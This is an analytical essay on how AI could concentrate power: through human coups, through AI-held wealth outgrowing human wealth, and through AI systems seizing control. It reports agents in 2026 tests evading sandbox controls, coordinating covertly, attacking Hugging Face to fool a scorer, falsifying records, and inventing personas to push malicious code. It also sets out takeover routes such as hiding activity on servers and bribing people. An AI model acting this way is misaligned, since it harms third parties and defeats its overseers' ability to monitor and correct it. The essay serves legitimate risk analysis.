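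The clearest difference between such a regime and earlier dictatorships would be how hard it would be to remove. Past dictators could lose power when their generals turned on them, a stronger rival appeared or they died. Stead and Hobbs suggest that AI could weaken all these limits by replacing the generals, preserving a lead over rivals and carrying on the ruler's values after death. These are only possibilities, and the last requires AI that keeps the same aims over a very long time.

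### Rule without a coup

Power could also become this concentrated while elections go on as usual. An 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar describes a United States in which the candidate who promises the best material benefits wins, and people accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours gives a more detailed story about an invented company, Apex AI. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under a council and gives Apex three of its nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers, which quietly favour the company. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power for US AI, the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal fails. Citizens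 ask their own AI assistants about the merger, but those are usually weaker versions made by the same two companies. By 2035 the executives could openly seize control but don't need to.

Nobody uses violence in this story, but Apex gains much of its power by deceiving the government and the public, so it is still a seizure of power in this report's sense. The oligarchs' rule might not be a seizure if they won their influence openly and voters were content to leave them in charge.

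AI could also make government more democratic. 80,000 Hours suggests that it might make public decisions more transparent and allow much more direct democracy by gathering and combining millions of people's preferences. The Apex story shows that this depends on whether parliament has access to independent AI. Compared with today, a parliament would be much stronger if it could examine the president's claims with equally capable AI from an independent supplier, but weaker if it had to ask the president's AI.

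A broader argument is that AI could weaken the incentives to treat people well. A modern state taxes its workers, so it gains revenue when schools, hospitals and roads make them more productive. Firms pay people whose skills they need, and workers who can stop production have bargaining power. AI that does nearly all their work would weaken all of these incentives at once. Some writers call the result the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which governments funded by oil or minerals rather than taxes on their citizens often become less accountable to them. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied only 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. If AI companies came to supply most of it, governments would have more reason to please those companies than to please voters.

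Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that European elites agreed to share wealth and power during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes threatened them and disrupted their factories. If machines ran the factories, that threat would shrink.

The state might also find the rich harder to tax. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and pays taxes on its profits, its employees and what it buys. The family converts the factory to make robots, which then grow its food and clean its house. It buys and sells little after that, so the state has few transactions to tax. Elites who live like this could have little reason to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Carvalho presents this outcome as a tail risk.

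There is some evidence that AI already helps governments contain unrest. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced unrest. But watching protesters is much easier than replacing an entire workforce, so these findings support only a small part of the argument.

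Resource-rich states also differ greatly in how they treat their people, so a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still look after them. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each was desperately poor in the 1970s, then spent decades under a single autocrat, and earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

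But Eibl and Hertog think rulers base welfare spending largely on what they think threatens their hold on power. If so, a ruler whose machines could deal with any uprising would have less reason to copy Oman. Norway is a more hopeful example, because it was already a democracy when it found oil, and its institutions have kept the benefits widely shared. But Norway still relies on human soldiers, officials and workers, so we can't infer from it whether democracy would survive once those people were no longer needed.

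The right to vote, at least, doesn't depend on having a job. Unemployed voters could elect a government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income. Carvalho worries that the AI industry would first use its wealth to buy influence through lobbying, donations and the media. 80,000 Hours adds that elections every few years might have little effect if the economy were changing very fast. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, where votes offer less protection. Voters in democracies may be better protected if they secure a share of the new wealth while their labour still gives them bargaining power.

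Competition between AI companies would solve only part of the problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open model that cost much less than people had thought necessary. Carvalho argues that if advanced AI becomes that cheap everywhere, no company will be able to coerce a country by cutting off its access to AI. He adds that large platforms could still dominate the market for AI applications, and that governments might restrict who can build AI. More importantly, AI replaces workers just as well when a hundred firms compete to sell it cheaply. Competition between states could make matters worse if a country that spent its income on its people fell behind one that spent it on more AI.

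### Whether wealth would fix people's positions

Even if everyone receives a comfortable income, AI could still concentrate power among the rich by making it easier to buy talent. Today that is surprisingly hard. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and funded it better for most of its history, but SpaceX still overtook it with an unusually talented staff. An investor often can't tell who is brilliant, and brilliant people may not want to work for him. With AI, anyone with enough computers could run as many copies of a talented worker as they liked. Money would then buy results more reliably, and people without money would lose their main way of competing with those who have it.

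Losing wages could keep poorer households from catching up with richer ones. For example, one household might have $1 million, live off the returns and leave the original sum untouched, while another has $10,000 and saves $20,000 a year from wages. Even without investment returns, the second household has $1,010,000 after 50 years and has caught up. If its wages disappear, it can catch up only by living on much less, investing better or receiving money from someone else.

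This argument draws on *The Great Leveler*, in which the historian Walter Scheidel attributes past large falls in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever to deliberate policy. According to the argument, whoever owns a lot when AI replaces labour will pass on a permanent advantage, and the best outcome is a very rich and very unequal society in which nobody can rise far.

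That is a loss for anyone who cares about social mobility, but it need not bring poverty. By one rough calculation, if American billionaires' wealth doubled sixteen times, donating or taxing 1% of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

The prediction that positions would become permanent is also uncertain. Heirs spend and divide their inheritances, investors back the wrong companies, and voters can tax large fortunes. Some of the new wealth would go to owners of computers, energy or land, who might not be today's richest people. AI advice could reduce bad investments, but two investors with equally good advisers might still choose different investments.

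A fixed class of owners is also not the same as a concentration of power. Barnett's point about uncoordinated wealth applies to tens of millions of shareholders too, and a further step would be needed before a small group of them controlled the government or the strongest AI.

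## AI systems seize power by force or deception

AI systems might also take power for themselves without waiting for a human coup. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, broke the case for expecting this into premises that people can dispute one at a time. A shortened version runs:

1. People build very capable AI systems that make plans and pursue goals.
2. Some of these systems have misaligned goals that reach far into the future.
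3. Gaining power serves those goals.
4. The systems are able to gain it.
5. People fail to correct them in time.

If all five premises hold, AI systems take power from humanity. In Carlsmith's more exact version, the systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, and they understand what gaining power would do for them. Their unintended power-seeking first causes more than $1 trillion of damage and then grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. He adds a final premise that this would be an existential catastrophe.

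The argument depends on all five premises, so small doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion only about a 33% chance. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by this route at about 5% by 2070, an estimate he called highly unstable. A year later he raised it to over 10%.

The first premise is less speculative than it was in 2021, because companies now sell agents that work alone for hours. In a later essay, however, Carlsmith says we could probably get a great deal of useful work from less dangerous AI that makes no plans of its own or pursues goals only a few minutes ahead. Looking for weaknesses in a piece of code, for example, doesn't require long-range aims. But customers also want AI that can run a company or carry out a research project, and a system that does this well has to plan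 and pursue results.

The second premise is open to a similar doubt, because most jobs are short. An AI with ten minutes to finish a program has no time to acquire a data centre and use it. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AI with goals that extend indefinitely into the future, though he expects demand for systems that can grow a company over five years or manage a pension. Long-range goals could also appear by accident, for example if developers train an AI to avoid harm and it ends up with the goal of minimising harm for all time.

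An AI system with long-range goals might still respect people enough to be safe. Bales mentions that training could teach AI systems firm rules against certain methods, and that language models may make it easier to give AI the goals we want. Carlsmith's original premise could be true even if nearly all systems behaved well nearly all the time. He claims only that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that look good enough to use.

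### When an AI would prefer takeover

The usual support for the third premise is that money, computers and influence help with almost any goal. But ten million dollars would help most people with their goals too, and most people don't steal it. Carlsmith admits that he left this step too vague in his earlier work. He now compares the AI's best plan for seizing power with the best thing it could do instead. Besides the chance of success, four things affect the choice:

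- **Satisfaction:** how much the AI likes the peaceful alternative.
- **Ambition:** how much it wants what it would have after succeeding.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- **Failure aversion:** how much it dislikes trying and failing.

His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal to get it and then live on the run. Invented scores show how these factors combine. Suppose keeping her job is worth 0 to her, having the money while on the run is worth 100, having to lie and steal subtracts 30 from that, and failure is worth −90. The theft is then worth 0.5 × (100 − 30) − 0.5 × 90 = −10, so she keeps her job. She would steal if her chance of success rose above about 56%. At 99%, the theft would be worth about 68, making the decision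 easy.

Older arguments relied heavily on a decisive strategic advantage because an AI that could take over easily, in many different ways, would hardly need to consider failure and could choose a route that avoided anything it disliked doing. Even a slight preference for ruling the world would then be enough to motivate a takeover. An AI with a 50% chance of success would try only if it wanted power much more or minded failure much less.

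The framework also gives people more options than making an AI perfectly trustworthy or confining it completely. Society prevents theft partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong. Similarly, monitoring could lower an AI's chance of success, training could strengthen its inhibitions, and a better peaceful alternative could make takeover less attractive. None would have to work perfectly, but all would matter less as takeover became easier.

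### Many systems together

Perhaps no AI system will ever have a decisive advantage. Carlsmith points out that when the first superintelligent system arrives, slightly weaker AI systems will already exist, some guarding it and others working for rival companies. He still finds it disturbingly plausible that the first system would have a decisive advantage if progress were extremely fast.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that a takeover wouldn't require superintelligence, because AI systems about as able as people could win if there were enough of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. By the estimates he uses, whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times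 the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. His figures assume that such a system arrives around 2036 and depend on rough estimates of computing costs, but the argument would hold even if the figures were far off.

Karnofsky argues that if people tried to switch the computers off, the AI systems would need only a modest amount of property safe from shutdown. They might bribe, threaten or persuade people to hold it for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. Until they had secured it, they could behave well, and people would keep building more of them because they were profitable. He compares this to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government until enough of them can act together.

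Another common reply is that AI systems belonging to many companies and governments would keep one another in check. Karnofsky says this wouldn't help if the systems coordinated against people. But he assumes that they do, so his argument shows only that AI systems could win if they united, and leaves open whether they would.

Whether AI systems would unite to seize power depends partly on how similar they are. Copies of one model may share the same aims, though each copy might instead want power for itself. AIs from two companies may have the same fault if their training methods are similar, whereas if the methods are very different, one company's AI may stay loyal when the other's does not. Systems with different aims could also make a deal, as human allies do.

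Carlsmith adds that people could lose control even if AI systems don't form an alliance. Suppose one company's AI goes rogue and the government asks a second company's AI to stop it. The second AI might stop obeying too, without having helped the first or expected its help. He thinks we may well avoid a single AI with a decisive advantage, but only by relying on other powerful AI systems. People's safety would then depend on those systems not seeking power, or on people being able to stop them if they did.

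The last premise is hard to accept if the first failures are small and easy to see, because people would switch off the systems and fix the fault. Karnofsky expects some warnings but doubts they would be enough, because civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs and can still break out quickly. To act on a warning, people would also have to give up something profitable. If a delivery company's AI were caught stealing computing time, other companies might tighten their security and keep using AI.

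### When force would pay

An AI system that gained power-to (the ability to bring about outcomes) might also seek power-over (power over people), to use their labour or to stop them switching it off. Bales gives two conditions under which it would be likely to use force to do so.

To dominate people and benefit from it, an AI must be neither too weak nor too strong. A weak system can't overpower people. A system far beyond human ability could do people's work better itself and would have little to fear from them, so it would gain little by controlling them. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". If AI improves gradually, it should pass through this zone. But the zone might not exist, because any system strong enough to dominate people might already be too strong to need them. It might also be brief, in which case an AI could dominate people for a few years and then leave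 them alone. A system with uneven abilities could stay in the zone longer if, for example, it were excellent at hacking but still needed people to repair power stations.

The other condition is that AI systems must gain more from force than from trade. Countries often buy from their neighbours what they could try to conquer, because war is expensive even for the winner and the attacker may lose. People under attack would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled. If several AI systems were competing for power, people might ally with some of them against the rest. The two conditions may also conflict, because people strong enough to be worth controlling may be hard to fight.

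Trade doesn't always help prevent war, however. Bales cites research by Martin and colleagues, who found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make it more likely because each country depends less on any one of the others. He suggests that trade with AI might therefore be most peaceful if only one advanced system existed. But people would then have no rival AI system to turn to for help.

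People could also lose power because an AI system takes the resources they need. If it covered most of the world's farmland with solar panels and data centres, people would starve even if it never gave anyone an order. This could happen even if the system didn't need their labour or fear their resistance. A stronger system might have less reason to control people, but the danger of it taking their resources would be greater.

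This path depends on how many resources the AI's goals require, which remains an open question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described the extreme case, in which an AI could use even the atoms in human bodies for something else. A system with modest goals would leave plenty for everyone, although Bales notes that a great many such systems could together exhaust the world's resources. Even an AI that needed a lot of farmland could buy it rather than take it, so the risk also depends on whether the AI would respect property once it no longer had to.

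An AI that seizes power to remove people as a threat or to take their resources intrudes on people alive at the time. To remove the threat, it has to kill people, confine them or restrict what they can do. To get their resources, it has to take what they live on. The severity of the harm can vary. Bales points out that keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies might be enough to stop them from being a threat, and governments already restrict some technologies in this way. Deception can delay the worst harm, but AI systems that secretly use a company's servers are taking its property even before then.

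### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data. The test designers estimated that 30–40% of these tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with reduced safeguards and got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

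*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They sent one another over 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

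In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out a way to produce the answers within hours. But the agents believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not set up that check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers.

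The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment, so they had not simply misunderstood the rules. Some also gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the group. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, though the ones investigators found were small tests. Greenblatt (2026) says in his own summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

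The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far more material than they could read. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and was one of the models under investigation. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the important questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

Less than two weeks after the attack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which staff compared two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to break into them. The staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and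 GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

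Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs. That rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also can't say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such actions "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in an unwelcome way more than a bid for power.

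The incidents give mixed evidence about whether people correct AI systems in time. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. Wijk and colleagues recount that OpenAI did investigate an outage on 5 July and wiped the system that agents were using to exchange messages. It allowed experiments to restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. AISI did better, stopping all its runs within an hour of the alert, although the agents had been acting against real targets for up to three days. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the attack on Hugging Face.

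Both incidents also support a modest version of the third premise. Access, information and allies were useful to agents whose tasks lasted only days, and the agents sought all three without permission. The incidents provide much less evidence about long-range goals, because nearly everything the agents did can be explained as an attempt to pass a test. The agents that sacrificed their own results are harder to explain this way, but they were helping others beat the same test, and OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in some situations. Stronger evidence of a long-range goal would be an agent that secretly kept control of computers after finishing its task, or accepted a poor score now to be in a better position next year.

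Cotra, one of the three investigators, is more alarmed. In a personal essay, she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She agrees that the agents were not pursuing a long-term plan or trying very hard to hide from people, but she fears that later agents could. She expects that by early 2027 the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a secret operation running inside an AI company, though they would also need a reason to do it.

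## AI-held wealth outgrows human wealth without taking any of it

AI systems could also come to hold most of the world's wealth without attacking or deceiving anyone, as in the story of the rich households. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early warning about where this could lead. He predicted that machines would speed up economic growth at least tenfold and drive human wages very low, though he expected people to be better off overall. He also predicted, more speculatively, that human values would no longer be the only thing shaping the future, and he thought this mattered more in the long run.

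Christiano argued that human wishes are almost the only force that pushes the world in a chosen direction. Companies have goals too, but they depend on people. He said it would be surprising to find PepsiCo controlling 30% of the world's resources in pursuit of a mission no human cared about, because PepsiCo is a group of people with a legal duty to serve other people. An automated company might lack that connection to people. People would also struggle to supervise an economy with the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and Christiano doubted that most of them would care much whether the machines holding resources shared their long-term values. But he thought laws or coordination could prevent this more easily than they could prevent faster growth or lower wages.

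### Why an early share could last

A few months earlier, in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), Christiano had described a deliberately oversimplified economy. Whoever controls resources this year controls what they produce next year. If everyone reinvests everything, the economy grows but nobody's share changes. If some people spend part of what they have, their share shrinks, and eventually the most patient investors hold nearly everything. Christiano divides the resources by the values they serve rather than by their legal owners, and those values can be anything from a moral theory to one politician's self-interest.

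Real fortunes don't behave like this. Christiano thinks the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, mainly because people are the most important resource and nobody can control the next generation, who don't reliably share their parents' values. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital also receives only about 0.3% of the world's income, because most income is paid as wages. Governments tax large fortunes, and when owners die, the managers who take over have slightly different aims.

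If owners can choose what their machines value, someone with 1% of the machines can give the same values to 1% of the next generation of machines. Once machines do the work, that owner also collects 1% of the income from labour. When the owner dies, an AI manager with the same aims can take over, and its copies can stay in charge indefinitely. An AI system that owned wealth could do the same for its own aims. Christiano suggests that machines able to argue as well as people might win political representation, and would then have no particular reason to vote for redistributive taxes at their own expense. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because a country could deny machines the vote and keep taxing them.

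Christiano called the result a "crystallization of influence" and thought it plausible but very far from certain. Crystallization requires reliable control over what machines value. A misaligned AI system might lack that control over its successors, and its aims could drift from one generation to the next, as a family's do.

### The arithmetic of outgrowing

Let H be the wealth that people direct today and A the wealth that AI systems direct. If H grows at a rate g and A at a faster rate k, both compounded continuously, then after t years people have H × e^(gt) and AI systems have A × e^(kt). The two are equal when e^((k − g)t) = H/A. Taking logarithms gives the time this takes:

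t = ln(H/A) / (k − g)

In an illustrative case, people start with 99 units of wealth that grow at 3% a year, and AI systems start with 1 unit that grows at 30%. With continuous compounding, AI-held wealth equals human wealth after ln(99)/0.27, or about 17 years.

| Years from now | Human-directed wealth | AI-directed wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 134 | 20 | 87% |
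| 17 | 165 | 164 | 50% |
| 25 | 210 | 1,808 | 10% |
| 50 | 444 | 3,269,000 | 0.014% |

When AI-held wealth equals human wealth, human wealth has grown to 1.67 times its original size. After 50 years it has grown to about 4.5 times, so people are much richer unless the population has grown as fast or the AI systems have pushed up the price of things people need, such as land and energy. People then control about 1/7,000 of the world's wealth, even though nobody has taken anything from them.

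The AI systems' initial share of wealth has little effect on when they catch up. If they started with 0.1% of all wealth instead of 1%, they would catch up less than nine years later. The gap between the growth rates matters much more. If AI-directed wealth grew at 4% instead of 30%, it would take about 460 years to catch up.

AI systems don't have to be better investors for their wealth to grow faster than people's. Everyone might earn 30% a year by investing in the same robot factories. If the AI systems reinvested all their returns while people spent an amount equal to 27% of their wealth each year, human wealth would grow at 3%, as in the table.

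### When the savers are people

The arithmetic is the same if people own A. Suppose a few families own 1% of the world's wealth and reinvest everything at 30%, while everyone else's wealth grows at 3%. The families own half of all wealth after 17 years and all but 0.014% after 50. This can happen even if their AI systems are perfectly obedient and everyone else gets richer.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expect something like this once machines can replace human labour. They argue that heavy saving is now partly self-correcting. When capital grows faster than the number of workers, each unit of capital earns less, and wages rise because workers are scarce. A worker with two hands, for example, has little use for a third hammer. Once robots can use the extra hammers, this correction stops, and they expect nearly all wealth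 to go to people who start out rich, save the most and invest for long-run growth without risking ruin.

Families have usually lost great fortunes because somebody eventually spent them. Trammell and Patel expect more owners to use trusts that leave wealth to their descendants but stop them from spending it quickly. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. US law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow one earning 30%. In the example, savers who had to spend 5% would catch up with everyone else after 21 years instead of 17.

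In a 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas objected that few people want wealth for its own sake. Most eventually have enough, and rich industrialists have often used their fortunes to win admiration, for instance by building libraries. Trammell answered that some people never seem to have enough, and that their fortunes would have taken over the economy if heirs had not squandered them or foundations had not given them away. This is a good reply because people who lose interest in growing richer also drop out of the competition, so the few who never lose interest could end up with nearly everything.

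Millions of uncoordinated savers would not be a concentration of power, for the reason Barnett gave, but four families that owned almost every power station and data centre probably would be.

### How wealth could come under AI direction

Courts today treat an AI system as property, not an owner, so A would start at zero if it included only what AI systems legally own. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes two ways investors could recover the cost of building a machine that can do human work. They could own the machine and keep its wages, or let it work for itself and repay the cost as a debt. A machine that worked for itself could save whatever it earned after paying off the debt.

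An AI system that lived on wages might be as unable to build a fortune as a person would be. In Hanson's model, builders produce new machine workers as fast as employers want them, and competition quickly drives down the machines' wages. An AI system would do better if it owned a business or had an ability that others couldn't copy.

In Hanson's model, under assumptions he calls conservative, the economy grows by 45% a year once machines can replace human workers. Human incomes may rise quickly even though human wages collapse, but only if people keep a constant fraction of all capital.

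AI systems could also direct wealth that belongs to people. For example, an AI system could invest a pension fund for its own purposes, with nobody able to stop it, while the accounts still list every saver by name.

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) imagines how whole companies might gradually stop involving people. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines because each change increases profits. Then a fund run by an algorithm buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but it is hard to say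 what purpose it serves.

Alexander then argues against his own story. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones had to sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of customers should lead back to a person. Chains of investors should too, making people the ultimate stockholders. He suggests a few exceptions. A company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to dig up steel might, by accident, keep each other in business forever. In a chain of a hundred companies, each might serve the one before it slightly badly, until the last served nobody's wishes. A philanthropist might also set up an automated charity solely to support mathematics research.

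Alexander isn't very worried about the charity, because with 0.1% of the money it would have only 0.1% of the influence. But its share could grow. If the charity put off the mathematics and reinvested everything at 30% a year while human wealth grew at 3%, it would be as rich as all of humanity after about 26 years.

### Whether the gap in growth would last

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls world growth "explosive" when it exceeds 30% a year. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, the sceptic points out that the US economy has grown at about 2% a year for more than a century, through the arrival of electricity, modern chemistry and computers. His opponent replies that AI able to replace human labour could raise growth greatly, at least for a while. None of the earlier technologies could replace people altogether, so the record of steady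 growth is useful evidence about AI that helps workers but much weaker evidence about AI that replaces them.

Under less dramatic forecasts, AI-directed wealth would take much longer to catch up with human wealth. In simulations that run to 2045, the research organisation RAND found that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If AI-directed wealth grew faster than human wealth by that margin, and people again started with 99%, the two would be equal after about 120 years. The difference in growth rates may be smaller than this, because RAND's figure is for the whole economy and people who own shares would receive some of the extra growth.

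Growth also runs into physical limits. In the example, AI-directed wealth grows more than three-million-fold in 50 years. A technical note from the funder Coefficient Giving says the size of an AI-driven boom would depend on how much people invest, how fast machines wear out, and whether land, energy or materials run short. If both kinds of wealth stopped growing after 25 years, people would keep about 10% of the total, rather than the 0.014% they have after 50 years of growth.

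People might keep earning wages for work that customers want a human to do. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of a concert, where human performers are part of what the audience pays for. But these wages would help people keep up with AI-held wealth only if AI systems also paid for human work. Patel points out that people will buy things from machines, but machines have no reason to pay a human to make them coffee. If he is right, people could pay one another good wages while money steadily left the human economy.

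The surest way for people to keep up would be to save more. If they earned the same 30% return as the AI systems and spent only 3% of their wealth each year, AI-held wealth would take 153 years to catch up with theirs, and physical limits would probably stop growth long before then. This wouldn't require people to live badly, because they would be spending a small part of a fast-growing fortune. But it would require nearly everyone to own shares in the new economy, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

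### Whether human owners would keep the returns

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge thinks humanity could lose its position even if people own everything at the start and everyone obeys the law. Millidge compares this to what happened to the aristocrats after the Industrial Revolution. They had seemed well placed to profit from it because they owned most of the capital, they controlled the government, and the new factories and railways needed enormous investment, yet they lost their position.

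One reason is that investors can't easily buy a share of everything. Most growth during an economic revolution comes from new firms, and many of these need little outside money. An industrialist could start with a small loan and one factory, then use its profits to build the next.

Another reason is that owners often don't know what their property is worth to somebody else. A landlord could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything the farm earned beyond the farmer's living costs, because he knew what the land would yield. He had no idea what a cotton mill on the same land would earn, so the mill owner kept most of the gain. If an AI system understood a new industry better than the people investing in it did, it could keep part of the gain too.

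Even if the existing owners lose only 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they have only half of it left after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks owners today probably capture less than half of the new value. If they lost half of their share in each round, they would have less than 1% of it left after seven.

Trammell and Patel expect existing owners to win from the same kind of change. They argue that entrepreneurs have been able to overtake old money because nobody owns a human entrepreneur. An AI entrepreneur would be a piece of capital, so its owner would also own what it built and could leave the AI to his children. Trammell and Patel agree that the best investments are getting harder to buy, and report that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. But they expect this to help rich people, who can buy into private firms, at the expense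 of everyone else. A commenter on their essay gave the same answer as Millidge, that AI systems will know more than human investors and will end up owning nearly all the capital.

The history of the aristocracy can't settle this, because the industrialists were people and had the right to keep what they earned. AI systems would need either that right or a way to hide their earnings. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build AI that works for itself, and he wants people to prevent the emergence of AI systems that can trade, copy themselves and cover their own costs. If people succeeded, most of the leaks he describes would go to other people. Humanity as a whole would lose nothing, although power might become more concentrated.

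His argument about managers is harder to answer, because it applies even if AI systems own nothing. A manager knows far more about a company than its shareholders do, and a shareholder with a small stake in thousands of companies has little reason to study any one of them. Suppose an AI manager reinvests all of a company's profits for forty years. The shareholders become very rich on paper, but the company's growth serves the manager's plans. If the manager can always convince them to wait another year for a dividend, their ownership gives them little control.

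### Firms and states that outgrow everyone else

A government or company could also use AI to outgrow its rivals without saving more than they do. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses a model in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If output today is Y and c is a constant, output after t years is Y/(1 − cYt). Growth speeds up because a larger economy can build more robots and AI, whose work increases output further.

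For example, suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. One country produces 60 units a year and initially grows at 6%, while the rest of the world produces 40 and initially grows at 4%. After 15 years the country produces 600 units a year and the rest of the world 100, so the country's share has risen from 60% to 86%. The formula gives infinite output before year 17, so it can describe only a limited period.

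Trade makes it harder for a country that starts small to outgrow the rest of the world. The US produces about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow the US. Forethought concludes that a country must start with more than half of world output. It thinks the US could reach that share if it led in AI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

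A bigger obstacle is that other countries can copy the leader's technology, which is also a problem for a regime that takes power in a coup. RAND describes one view that the leader's advantage fades as AI spreads, and an opposing view that it becomes permanent. Forethought expects technology to spread by default, because American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad and most of the factories and workers they need are in other countries. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized the government in a coup might do this, in which case the US would outgrow other countries peacefully, but its rulers would already have taken power from other Americans.

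Forethought considers it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI might acquire $1 trillion of factories and robots. If these could copy themselves every month, the company would have $512 trillion of them after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. If copying took a year, as Forethought originally estimated, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion by then. Forethought now considers fast copying more plausible than it did when it made that estimate. The government would have strong reasons to step in. If it didn't, the result would be a concentration of power or a loss of control, depending on whose aims the company's AI served.

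### Resources that nobody owns

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Whoever collected the rest could own almost all of the solar system's energy while people kept everything they had, as in the earlier case where AI systems settle the galaxy and leave Earth alone. Space would also leave room for much more economic growth. An economy growing at 30% a year, compounded continuously, takes about 69 years to grow a billionfold.

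If a country with 60% of world output collected 60% of the new energy from space, its lead would not grow, but Forethought notes that it might become more permanent. On Earth, a leader eventually runs out of new technology to discover, and other countries catch up. A country that had claimed 60% of the solar system would keep that advantage even after everyone had the same technology. The lead would grow if the first to arrive could take nearly everything, which Forethought considers plausible but uncertain.

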